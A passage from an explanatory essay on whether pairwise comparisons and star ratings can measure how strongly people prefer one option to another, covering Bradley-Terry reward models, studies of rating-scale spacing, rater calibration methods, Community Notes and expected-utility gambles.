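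Few data sets are large enough for tests of this kind. Chatbot Arena, a platform on which people compare the responses of competing language models, is among the largest. Sun and colleagues put it at 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Spread evenly, that is only about 200 comparisons for each pair of models, although a test could pool evidence from many pairs. Experiments on individual choice are much smaller, and Ryan notes that they rarely give the same person the same choice more than three times.

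The data for reward models are even sparser. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that they typically contain only one comparison between any two responses, which cannot show how often the same response would win if the comparison were repeated. Reward models are therefore fitted to pooled comparisons, on the assumption that responses with similar features have similar rewards. One comparison of each of a thousand similar pairs can then substitute for a thousand comparisons of one pair. The estimated frequency may therefore reflect differences between people or between responses, as well as one person's inconsistency. In the usual interpretation that Sun and colleagues describe, each annotator is perfectly consistent, and all the randomness comes from which annotator makes the comparison.

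### A spelling error and dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum imagine two improvements to an AI system's answers. One fixes an obvious spelling error and changes nothing else. The other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. People would choose the improved answer nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important, even though the second matters far more.

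Davidson and Marschak had noticed the same difficulty in 1958. A person will always choose six cents over five, and $5,000 over nothing, so both choices have probability 1. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the sixth cent would add as much utility as the $5,000. They recalled an old adage from the psychology of sensation, that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". Their theory therefore excludes probabilities of 0 and 1.

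Supporters of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that "nearly every time" covers many different frequencies. Under the logistic model, an answer that wins 99 per cent of the time is 4.6 units ahead, and one that wins 99.99 per cent of the time is 9.2 units ahead. Such frequencies are hard to measure. If an answer wins 100 comparisons out of 100, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the gap is at least 3.5 units, but we can't put an upper limit on it. This is a problem of efficiency, and more comparisons would reduce it.

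A method that needs fewer comparisons is to write intermediate answers, each of which beats the one below it about 73 per cent of the time, and count the steps. If there are nine steps between the dangerous advice and the accurate advice, the gap is 9 units, and there is no need to measure a win rate of 99.99 per cent directly.

Counting steps works only if the noise is the same at every step and for every pair, and the spelling example suggests that it is not. The two answers differ by only one word, so a reader's preference for a brisk style that day affects both equally and the errors cancel. With almost no noise left, a trivial improvement wins nearly every time. Two pieces of medical advice may differ in length, tone and detail as well as accuracy, so that comparison is noisy, and the accurate answer wins because the gap is large.

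A win frequency measures the size of the preference gap relative to the noise. If the noise is equal across pairs, a higher win rate means a stronger preference, and the spelling correction could win as often as the medical one only if it mattered as much. The example is therefore an objection to assuming equal noise, and does not show that frequencies can never measure intensity. But this does little to help reward models in practice, because their training data mix pairs of almost identical responses with pairs that have little in common.

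The statistician Leonard Savage described a similar case in a letter to Duncan Luce, which Baccelli and Mongin recount. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and between the pony and a better bicycle, but he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. His choices make the gap between the bicycles look large, although it should be the sum of two small gaps. With only these three options, an F that rises steeply between the small gaps and their sum could still fit. But suppose there is a third, even better bicycle, and the boy always takes the better of any two bicycles but wavers between the pony and each of them. Then the step from the worst bicycle to the middle one and the step from the middle one to the best would each have to be larger than either the step from the worst bicycle to the pony or the step from the pony to the best bicycle. No F can fit,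 because both pairs of steps must add up to the same total. The likely explanation is again that the errors of similar options cancel.

Baccelli and Mongin raise a more basic objection, which they also make against measuring intensity with gambles. Debreu's conditions concern only choice probabilities, so the theorem cannot show that differences in u represent differences in preference. They add that random choice models describe people who either have no stable ranking or make mistakes in acting on the one they have, and they find it strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences. This seems too strong for people who only make mistakes, since someone can have definite preferences and still misread an answer.

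Their main objection is harder to avoid, and terminology in the literature illustrates it. If we let γ be eᵘ, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(i, j) = γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

Fang and colleagues call u the utility and γ the strength, while Sun and colleagues call γ the utility and u the reward. Equal differences in u correspond to unequal differences in γ, but u and γ give identical predictions about every comparison. We therefore could not tell which of them measures intensity, even from a data set that satisfied all of Debreu's conditions. As with ratings, choosing u as the measure requires the further assumption that an error of a given size corresponds to the same amount of preference everywhere on the scale. Testing the quadruple condition can refute this assumption but cannot establish it.

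### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need to measure intensity. If a system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score, it will return the same response under any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward. They therefore propose a weaker aim, order consistency, which requires the learned reward to rank any two responses in the same order as the true reward. They assume that annotators are more likely to be right when the two responses differ more in true reward, but don't specify the shape of this relationship.

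This aim allows simpler methods. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison, without using the competing response as input, and use the classifier's score as the reward. They compared this method with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two data sets, and report that it was effective.

Order consistency does not help with choices that depend on the size of a gap, such as whether to take B or an even chance of A or C. Their definition also covers the order of responses to different prompts, which comparisons within prompts cannot identify, because the constant c(x) can move all the responses to one prompt above or below all the responses to another. The constant doesn't matter when choosing between answers to a single prompt.

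### Combining ratings and comparisons

Ratings contain some information that comparisons lack. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, use one latent utility to explain both kinds of data. An evaluator either gives an item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or chooses between two items. In the notation used here, a simple model of this kind is

P(thumbs-up for i) = F((uᵢ − τ)/s₁) and P(i, j) = F((uᵢ − uⱼ)/s₂),

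where τ is the threshold for approval, and s₁ and s₂ allow the two tasks to differ in noise.

Goldberger and Rudi want to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants, with a limited number of evaluations. Ratings are useful early because a few can show roughly how good an item is, while random comparisons would often match two poor candidates. Comparisons are more useful later, for ordering the strongest candidates. The two kinds of data also interact. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and then B beats C. The last result raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D, although neither took part, and a later rating of B can change the estimates for all four. Goldberger and Rudi also cite Fageot and colleagues (2026), who found that combining ratings and comparisons can improve estimates of latent utility.

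Most of this is a gain in efficiency, but ratings can also help with identification because they contain information about the average level of utility, which comparisons do not. Goldberger and Rudi warn that an algorithm that rewards learning about the average will ask for too many ratings, since the average has no effect on which items are best. For a reward model, however, this information could be useful. If people apply the same threshold τ to every prompt, ratings place all responses relative to a common point and so remove the free constant for each prompt. But if people expect more of an answer to an easy question, τ changes with the prompt and the constant is free again.

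Thumbs-up ratings don't supply a common unit. Doubling the noise in both tasks for one prompt has the same effect on the data as moving all its responses halfway towards the threshold. Star ratings could distinguish the two explanations because they have several thresholds. Doubling the noise would halve the estimated distance between the thresholds for four and five stars, while moving the responses would leave it unchanged. Star ratings can therefore provide the unit that comparisons lack, but only if the true distance between those thresholds is the same for every prompt.

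## How evenly do people space the points on a rating scale?

Researchers can't observe a person's thresholds directly, but they can ask people to rate something measurable, such as height, and compare the ratings with the measurements. Oswald did this in 2007 with 219 students at Warwick University, who marked how tall they felt for their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall". He coded the marks from 0 to 10 and compared them with the students' measured heights.

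A straight line explained 56 per cent of the variation in the marks, and a curve explained 57 per cent. The curve flattened slightly towards the top, but the curvature was only just significant in the whole sample and not significant for men or women separately. Part of the flattening may come from pooling the two groups, because men were taller and their line was less steep. Ten extra centimetres of height raised men's marks by about 2.0 points and women's by about 2.6.

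A good linear fit is weaker evidence of even spacing than it seems. Suppose the true value of each point from 0 to 10 is its square, so the step from 9 to 10 is 19 times the step from 0 to 1. If people use all eleven points equally often, the correlation between the points and their true values is still 0.96. With noisy data and only about 110 people of each gender, a test could easily miss a moderate curve.

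### Ratings and later decisions

Satisfaction can't be measured objectively, so Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared ratings with what people did next. They used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the surveys recorded whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a combined set of variables such as income, education and employment.

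The probability of leaving fell almost in a straight line as satisfaction rose, though a little more steeply at the bottom of the scale. The pattern was similar when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person only with themselves in other years.

However, this line combines two unknown functions, one from satisfaction to the rating and one from satisfaction to the chance of quitting. Suppose satisfaction s runs from 0 to 1, a worker's rating r is 10√s, and the worker's chance of quitting is 0.3 − 0.2√s. The chance of quitting is then 0.3 − 0.02r, which is a straight line in r even though the reporting function, 10√s, is curved.

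Two curves would be unlikely to cancel like this in four areas of life and three countries, unless satisfaction affects the chance of leaving in much the same way everywhere. But evenly spaced ratings don't imply a straight line either. If choices follow a logistic curve, the chance of leaving, once below one half, falls more and more slowly as satisfaction rises, so evenly spaced ratings would produce a slight bend like the one Kaiser and Oswald found.

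### A measure of uneven spacing

Kaiser and Lepinteur wanted to know how uneven people's scales are, and how uneven they would have to be to overturn published results. For a scale with K points, they take the K − 1 gaps between the true values of adjacent points and rescale them to add up to 1. Their measure of non-linearity is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value:

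C = SD(gaps) / [√(K − 2)/(K − 1)].

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale.

If the gaps on a five-star scale are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 : 4, their shares of the whole scale are 0.273, 0.182, 0.182 and 0.364, with a standard deviation of 0.075. The largest possible standard deviation for five points is √3/4, or 0.433, so C, the ratio of the two, is 0.174.

On this scale, four stars are halfway between two stars and five. The person who gave answers A, B and C two, four and five stars would be indifferent between B and a 50–50 chance of A or C. With evenly spaced stars, this person would prefer B. If we treat each star rating as a single value, no spacing with a C value below 0.174 removes that preference for B.

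C does not depend on where the large gaps are, because Kaiser and Lepinteur thought there was too little evidence to treat some positions differently from others. It equals the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap and then by √(K − 2), where K is the number of points, so the same relative unevenness gives a lower C on a longer scale. On an eleven-point scale, gaps that grow by equal amounts until the last is ten times the first also have a C of 0.174.

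### The slider task

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each person then saw the eleven points on a line, with the two ends fixed and the nine points between them at random positions. They moved these nine points until the spacing matched how they had understood the scale when answering. To check that they understood the task, they first had to reproduce a scale with a larger gap between 3 and 4 than between 7 and 8.

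Kaiser and Lepinteur's preferred estimate uses the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. They assumed that some people stop moving a slider before it reaches the intended place, so they estimated how much each person's final positions depended on the random starting positions and corrected for it. They also set C to zero for people whose sliders were nearly even and who said they had meant them to be equal.

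The average C was 0.174, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.161 to 0.187. Other ways of treating the data gave averages between 0.149 and 0.198. About 36 per cent of people said they wanted perfectly even spacing, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5.

This average happens to equal the C of the five-star example. If people space stars that unevenly, star ratings may not be enough to determine even the choice between B and the coin toss. Kaiser and Lepinteur call the unevenness mild, but sliders left at their random starting positions would have an average C of only about 0.3.

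However, careless placement tends to increase C because C cannot fall below zero. Someone who wanted equal gaps but misplaced each slider by about 0.4 of a point would have a C of about 0.17. The narrow confidence interval therefore overstates the evidence against even spacing.

The average positions of the nine sliders were 1.10, 1.90, 2.83, 3.82, 4.88, 5.92, 7.04, 8.06 and 9.00. If these positions were one person's scale, its C would be only 0.03, so individual departures from even spacing largely cancel out in a big group. But the sliders' random starting positions are also evenly spaced on average, so sliders that people barely moved would also make the averages more even.

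### Prompts, jumps, height and weight

Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the sliders with three other methods:

- They told a random part of a British sample to treat the satisfaction scale as evenly spaced. If people already did so, the instruction should not change the distribution of answers.
- They used data from Correa Mackliff (2025), who asked people to state the size of the jump between each pair of adjacent points.
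- They asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and then report the actual figures. The average height of the people who chose each point shows how far apart the points are.

| Method | People | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders, preferred estimate | 883 | 0.174 |
| Instruction to space the points evenly | 584 | 0.119 |
| Reported jumps | 508 | 0.124 |
| Height, in 2024 and 2026 | 1,147 and 976 | 0.137 and 0.140 |
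| Weight, in 2024 and 2026 | 1,147 and 976 | 0.171 and 0.235 |

The estimates are similar in size, and Kaiser and Lepinteur take 0.20 as a rough upper bound for the average. But the methods give different shapes for the scale. In Correa Mackliff's data, the average gap grows at every step, from 0.72 between 0 and 1 to 1.44 between 9 and 10, while the slider data show no such trend.

If the reported jumps are right, people give points more sparingly near the top of the scale, as in Oswald's example of someone reluctant to approach the maximum. Some of the apparent diminishing returns to income would then come from how people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur acknowledge that their tests could not establish the exact reporting function.

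### Published results under uneven spacing

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 wellbeing papers in leading economics journals. For each coefficient, they calculated the smallest C that would reverse its sign. Small coefficients are easier to reverse. So are coefficients on variables whose effects differ greatly along the scale, because a change in spacing can give more weight to the part where the effect has the opposite sign.

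About 25 per cent of the coefficients can change sign at a C of 0.15 to 0.20, and about 60 per cent can if any increasing spacing is allowed. But 81 per cent of the coefficients are for control variables that the papers did not print. The results behind the papers' conclusions reverse less easily, and those significant at the 5 per cent level almost never reverse in the plausible range. One exception is in a 2014 paper by Layard and colleagues, where education has a positive coefficient that is significant at the 1 per cent level but reverses at a C of only 0.049.

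Changing the spacing can remove a result's statistical significance more easily than it can reverse its sign. About 85 per cent of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under plausible spacing. Among results with p-values below 0.001, 95 per cent remain significant at the 5 per cent level under any spacing that keeps the scale points in order.

The choice of plausible range is open to question because it comes from an eleven-point scale, while about 41 per cent of the coefficients come from scales with five points or fewer. In the case of the Easterlin paradox, reversing the American result requires the lower of the two gaps on a three-point scale to be 2.11 times the upper one. This gives a C of 0.36, which is well outside the plausible range. But on a three-point scale, C is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap, and for the sliders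 that figure was about 0.52. By this standard, the reversal needs less unevenness than people showed in the slider task.

The estimate of 25 per cent may therefore be too low for short scales. It may also be too high. If people's spacing is unrelated to the variables under study, regressions on large samples depend mostly on the average scale, which was much more even than most individual scales.

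Ratios of effects are sensitive to the assumed spacing even when the signs of the effects are not. Kaiser and Lepinteur used a survey of 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would offset the loss of life satisfaction from unemployment. For someone on the median income of $54,000, this was about $226,000 a year with even spacing, but ranged from $186,000 to $312,000 if C could be as high as 0.20. Across the published studies that included both variables, the average effect of unemployment was two to five times that of a one-unit rise in log income under plausible spacing, and one to ten times under any spacing.

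An unknown reporting function cancels out of the rate of exchange between two factors only when the changes in both are small and start from the same point. Unemployment and income may affect people at different parts of the scale, in which case uneven spacing changes the two measured effects by different amounts.

Other subjective scales have the same problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 16 papers from the top five economics journals, with 23,104 coefficients, on topics such as trust and risk. If the points can be spaced in any way that keeps their order, 58 per cent of the coefficients can change sign for trust, 56 per cent for attitudes to risk, 44 per cent for political preferences and 47 per cent for other topics. The figure for wellbeing papers in the same journals is 41 per cent. The researchers did not measure how people space the points on the non-wellbeing scales.

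### Why people might space the points evenly

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) argues that even spacing is the rational choice for anyone who wants to be understood. Plant starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative. Survey respondents can't ask everyone else what a 7 means to them, so they have to guess how others will use the scale.

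The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem by asking students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks that an evenly spaced scale is a similar meeting point. People already know even spacing from measuring length and weight. A scale can be uneven in endlessly many ways, and nobody could guess which one a respondent had chosen. He doesn't claim that people consciously reason this way, since they can pick up the convention as they learn a language.

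By this argument, people might space points evenly when no other convention exists. But if customers usually give five stars to any satisfactory delivery, a customer who wants to be understood will do the same. A five-star rating will then cover everything from adequate to superb, and the four lower ratings will distinguish degrees of failure.

Plant also argues that uncertainty about how people use a scale is no reason to stop treating it as evenly spaced. This is reasonable advice for a friend choosing between B and the coin toss on the person's behalf, because B is the better choice if the larger gaps are as likely to be at the bottom as at the top. But a best guess about the spacing does not measure how strongly this person prefers B to A.

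Part of Plant's evidence comes from a study in which Krueger and Schkade asked the same people about their feelings on two occasions. The answers varied by about the same amount whether people were happy or unhappy. If each point stood for ten times as much happiness as the one before, the happiness of people who answered 10 would have to vary a thousand times as much as that of people who answered 7, which Plant finds implausible. This rules out extreme scales, but to infer even spacing we must also assume that true feelings vary equally at every level. Ordinal regression needs much the same assumption to recover the distances between points.

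Experiments with verbal labels give mixed results. When Van Praag (1991) asked people to place six labels from "very bad" to "very good" between 1 and 1,000, they spaced the labels roughly equally. But in his earlier paper, Plant reports an experiment by Lantz (2013) in which people saw five-point scales labeled only at the ends and perceived larger gaps near the ends than in the middle.

### From life satisfaction to the quality of an answer

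People usually know their height in an agreed unit before they rate it, so even spacing for height shows that they can convert a familiar quantity into points. Satisfaction may have no such unit. To apply the height results to satisfaction, Kaiser and Lepinteur have to assume that people use scales the same way whatever they are rating. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, since C was 0.14 for height and 0.24 for weight among the same 976 people.

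The slider and jump tasks are about satisfaction itself, but they work only if people feel distances between levels of it. Someone who only ranks their feelings can still move the sliders, and may space them evenly because the numbers are evenly spaced. Some of the 36 per cent who wanted perfectly even spacing may have done this. Plant treats the existence of felt magnitudes as a separate condition and thinks we cannot test it empirically. He relies instead on introspection, citing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's example that a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe. The example makes it plausible that some differences in feeling have a size, but it doesn't show that people can judge the ten distances in the slider task.

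Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the spacing of ratings only for life satisfaction, height and weight, and they call for evidence on a wider range of scales. Ratings of a chatbot's answers could be spaced differently because raters may have to follow instructions. If the instructions reserve one star for answers with a dangerous error, the gap between one star and two could be far larger than the other gaps, even for a rater who spaces life satisfaction ratings evenly.

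## What changes when the ratings come from different people?

An average star rating pools people who may use the stars differently. To allow for this, we can give each person i a separate reporting function:

r_ij = g_i(u_ij),

where u_ij is the utility of option j to person i. Suppose that two raters score answers for quality and agree exactly about how good each answer is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The strict rater moves up a star at 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the lenient one at 10, 20, 35 and 60.

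| Quality of the answer | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 star | 3 stars |
| 45 | 2 stars | 4 stars |
| 65 | 3 stars | 5 stars |

If the strict rater sees only the answer of quality 65 and the lenient rater sees only the answer of quality 45, the better answer gets three stars and the worse one gets four.

One person's ratings show the order of that person's preferences, but comparing ratings from different people doesn't show whose utility is higher, because we can stretch or shift each person's utilities separately and adjust g_i to keep the ratings the same. Differences in strictness average out if many randomly chosen people rate every item, much as uneven spacing largely averaged out in the slider task, but a conference paper may have only three reviewers.

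### Standardising each rater's scores

A common remedy is to subtract each rater's mean from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose that the raters agree about utility and that each g_i is a straight line, so r_ij = a_i + b_i·u_j with b_i above zero. If the items that a rater sees have mean utility m and standard deviation s, the rater's scores have mean a_i + b_i·m and standard deviation b_i·s. The standardised score is then

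(a_i + b_i·u_j − a_i − b_i·m)/(b_i·s) = (u_j − m)/s.

The rater's habits a_i and b_i cancel, but m and s remain, so the scores are comparable only if the raters saw similar items. Suppose two raters use the scale identically, but one rates answers of quality 7, 8 and 9 and the other rates answers of quality 1, 2 and 3. Both sets of standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The answer of quality 3 now outranks the answer of quality 8, although the raw ratings had them in the right order.

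Curved reporting functions cause errors in standardised scores even when raters judge the same items. If one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 stars and another gives them 1, 2 and 5, the middle answer's standardised score is 0 for the first rater and −0.39 for the second. Small samples add more error, since three papers give a poor estimate of a reviewer's mean score and a worse one of the standard deviation. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

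When people rate their own lives, standardising can remove what researchers want to measure. Someone who gives 80 out of 100 to their health, home and job may be a generous rater or may have a good life. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) reject standardising for this reason in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*.

### Personal thresholds

Another approach is to fit an ordinal regression with separate thresholds for each person. Koren and Sill (2011), in *OrdRec*, did this for recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film. In the notation used here, the model is

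P(r_ij ≤ k) = F(τ_ik − u_ij),

where τ_ik is user i's threshold between k stars and k + 1. The system estimates u_ij from everyone's ratings by giving each user and each film a short list of numbers and combining the two lists. In a later paper, *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, Koren and Sill tested the approach on ratings from Netflix and Yahoo! Music. The model predicts a probability for every possible rating, so it can distinguish a film that a user will almost certainly give three stars from one that the user will either love or hate.

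As in any ordinal regression, the zero point is arbitrary, and here each user has a separate one. The model therefore can't determine which of two users likes a film more, but a system that only has to choose a film for one of them doesn't need this comparison. Utility is again measured in units of the noise, so one user's utility gaps can be compared with another's only if an error of typical size represents the same amount of utility for both.

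If all users agree about the items, differences in strictness help rank them. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies users who like an item exactly when its score is above their personal threshold. Suppose three items score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. A user with a threshold of 0.3 separates the worst item from the other two, and a user with a threshold of 0.55 separates the best. Together they reveal the whole order. Two users with the same threshold could not, because their ratings would be identical.

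But the platform doesn't know anyone's threshold in advance. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of n items takes a number of users proportional to n², while sorting the items in pairs takes about n log n comparisons. For a perfect ranking of randomly drawn items, the expected number of users is infinite. This is because it takes about 1/x users to find one whose threshold falls between two neighbouring items a distance x apart, and tiny gaps are common enough to make the average of 1/x infinite.

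Even ratings from an unlimited number of users would not reveal how strongly users prefer one item to another. The share of users who like an item is the share whose thresholds lie below its score, so a large difference in likes between two items may only mean that many users' thresholds lie between the two scores.

### Calibration questions

If everyone rates the same thing, differences between their answers must come from error or from how they use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked people 18 "calibration questions", each answered from 0 to 100. Nine were visual and asked how dark a circle is, how curvy some lines are or how large a region of an imaginary continent is. The other nine described a situation, such as having a poor memory, and asked people to rate that aspect of their lives as if the situation were their own.

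Let w be the average rating that people would give to some state of affairs. Person i's rating is then

r = γ + α_i + β_i(w − γ) + error.

The "shifter" α_i measures how high the person's ratings are, and the "stretcher" β_i measures how widely they spread. The centre γ was about 60 in these data. Someone with a shifter of 8 and a stretcher of 1.2 gives 80 to what the average person rates 70, and 56 to what the average person rates 50. Without error, two calibration questions would be enough to find both numbers. The method has four assumptions:

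- Apart from error, any person's ratings are a straight-line function of any other person's.
- A calibration question presents everyone with the same state of affairs.
- People use the scale for the question of interest as they do, on average, for calibration questions with similar ratings.
- Errors are independent of each other, of people's stretchers and of the wellbeing that the survey is trying to measure.

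A straight-line relationship between two people's ratings doesn't imply a straight-line relationship between ratings and utility. If everyone's ratings have the form a_i + b_i·G(u), with the same curve G, we can convert one person's ratings exactly into another's and still not know whether the step from 60 to 70 adds as much utility as the step from 70 to 80.

Visual questions satisfy the second assumption best, since people may fill in the missing details of a described life differently. But it is less clear that people rate a grey circle the way they rate their own happiness. People's average ratings of their own lives correlated at only 0.12 with their average ratings on the visual questions, compared with 0.39 for the described situations. The higher correlation could mean that people use the scale more similarly for their own lives and the described situations, or that they project their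 own lives into the descriptions. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, so a general correction misses the rest.

Benjamin and colleagues' main sample was 3,358 American online workers who passed quality checks. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95 per cent of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. Even with 18 calibration questions, the estimates of each person's shifter and stretcher were too noisy to correct that person's answers, because the correction divides by an uncertain stretcher. The researchers instead corrected averages, variances and correlations for the whole sample.

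The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70, the average for life satisfaction, and less similarly around 55, the average for freedom from anxiety. The estimated variance of people's wellbeing fell by more than half, but about four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error and the rest from correcting for differences in scale use.

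As a check, people rated how tall they were and also gave their height in feet and inches. With both measures in standard deviations, the slope between them rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction. This rise is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because removing error shrinks the standard deviation of the ratings, and dividing by a smaller number raises the slope.

### Beating a coin toss with arbitrary scales

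Wang and Shah prove that scores can be informative beyond each rater's ranking even without calibration questions or a model of scale use, which many researchers assume is impossible. In their example, two reviewers score one paper each, with the two papers assigned at random. Each reviewer's reporting function can be any strictly increasing function. Since neither reviewer scores both papers, a method that relies on rankings can only guess which paper is better.

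Always choosing the paper with the higher score need not do better. If one reviewer's scores are always above the other's, the rule picks whichever paper the lenient reviewer got, and is right half the time. Wang and Shah's method sometimes picks the lower score:

1. Find the difference d between the two scores.
2. Calculate w = d/(1 + d), which rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows.
3. Choose the paper with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, and otherwise choose the other.

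Suppose two papers are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and each goes to a different reviewer. One reviewer reports the paper's exact value and the other adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The difference is 0.5, so w is ⅓ and the method picks the better paper with probability ⅓. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The difference is 1.5, so w is 0.6 and the method picks the better paper with probability 0.8. The average of the two probabilities is about 0.57.

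The same argument works for any two increasing functions f₁ and f₂. Let x₁ be the value of the better paper and x₂ the value of the worse one. The better paper's lead is f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) under one assignment and f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₂) under the other. These add up to

[f₁(x₁) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₂(x₁) − f₂(x₂)],

which is positive because both functions are increasing. One lead may be negative, but the other must then be larger in size. The method trusts larger differences more, so it is right more than half the time.

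No rule without randomness can guarantee this. If a rule ever picks the paper with the lower score, it fails when both reviewers use the same scale and the papers get those scores, because it is then wrong under at least one of the two assignments. Even with many reviewers, choosing by average score can still be no better than chance, because one reviewer with a large enough bias decides which paper wins. Wang and Shah's method keeps its advantage if we apply it to pairs of reviewers and take a majority vote.

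The guarantee reduces accuracy when reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation with two accurate reviewers, the method chose the better paper about 62 per cent of the time, while choosing the paper with the higher score would always have been right. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the method was right about 54 per cent of the time.

The result shows that scores can help guess an order, but they don't identify intensity. As with a single rater, a change in the reporting functions can offset any stretching of the papers' values, so the scores of 1.8 and 0.3 are equally consistent with a huge difference in quality and a tiny one. They don't identify the order either, since a lenient enough reviewer could have given 1.8 to the worse paper. The advantage over guessing without the scores comes from the random assignment.

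### Quality and viewpoint in Community Notes

Community Notes, the system X uses to attach fact-checks to posts, has to separate quality from the raters' tastes, which we haven't needed to do so far. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and an algorithm estimates each note's quality after allowing for the raters' political viewpoints. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that the ratings alone can't separate quality from viewpoint.

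Leaving out some constants, the core model is

r_ij = q_j + p_i·s_j,

where q_j is the note's quality, s_j its political slant and p_i the reviewer's viewpoint. Negative values are left-wing and positive values right-wing. Now subtract any number c from every viewpoint and add c·s_j to every note's quality. The predicted rating is (q_j + c·s_j) + (p_i − c)·s_j, which is the same as before. Gamba and colleagues give an example with three reviewers and two notes, in which c is 1:

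| | Original account | Shifted account |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' viewpoints | −0.5, 0, 2 | −1.5, −1, 1 |
| Quality of note A (slant −1) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B (slant 1) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratings of note A | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 |
| Ratings of note B | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

Every rating is the same in both accounts, but note A is better in one and note B in the other. To choose between the accounts, we would have to know which reviewer is neutral. A finer scale or more reviewers wouldn't help.

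The fitted model still gives one answer because it penalises large parameter values, a standard technique called regularisation. The penalty on viewpoints pushes c towards the value that makes them average zero, while the penalty on quality pushes c towards zero. Gamba and colleagues prove that, if quality is unrelated to slant and slants average zero, the fitted c is a fraction of the average reviewer's viewpoint. In simulations with equal penalties, the fraction was about half when the average was close to neutral. If reviewers lean right on average, the model overrates right-leaning notes. A relatively heavier penalty on quality brings the ranking closer to true quality, and a lighter one brings it closer to the average reviewer's opinion.

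These results come from proofs and simulated ratings, since nobody has an independent record of the true quality of real notes. The analysis leaves out filters that Community Notes applies, but filtering the ratings can't reveal who is neutral. Outside information, such as notes that experts have already judged or signs of quality like citing sources, could reveal this.

Training an AI agent on comparisons from several experts can raise a similar problem. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward difference between two options by a trust value for each expert, which is negative for experts who consistently choose the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed rewards would learn the opposite behaviour. The method therefore has to assume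 that most experts are reliable.

### Comparing scale use and comparing welfare

Correcting for differences in strictness among people who rate the same answer doesn't require comparing their welfare, because they are judging the answer's quality. When people rate their life satisfaction, each person is judging a different life, and researchers often want to know who is better off or who gained more.

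Suppose that, after calibration, one person's life satisfaction rises from 60 to 70 and another's from 60 to 65. If a point represents three times as much welfare for the second person as for the first, the second gained more. Yet both could give the same ratings to every circle and described situation in the calibration questions, because those questions show which number a person assigns to a situation, not how much it matters to them.

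Benjamin and colleagues therefore call their corrected measure "common-scale" wellbeing rather than "true" wellbeing. They note that to compare the welfare of groups with it, economists must also assume that people understood the question as asking about utility in the intended sense, and that a group's welfare is the average of some increasing function of its members' utilities. Economists must then assume that the common scale is that function, and calibration questions can't test this last assumption.

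## Which further measurements can reveal intensity?

To learn how much things matter even to one person, researchers have to record something that depends on the size of a preference as well as its direction. The person who gave answers A, B and C two, four and five stars could have utilities of (0, 1, 10) or (0, 9, 10), so we need a measurement that shows how far B lies between A and C.

### Gambles

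Suppose the person can have either B for certain or a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. The gamble becomes more attractive as p rises, so at some value of p the person is indifferent. If the person ranks gambles by expected utility, then at that value

u(B) = p · u(C) + (1 − p) · u(A).

If we set u(A) to 0 and u(C) to 1, this becomes u(B) = p. A person indifferent at p = 0.1 gives B a utility of 0.1, which matches (0, 1, 10), while a person indifferent at p = 0.9 gives it 0.9, which matches (0, 9, 10).

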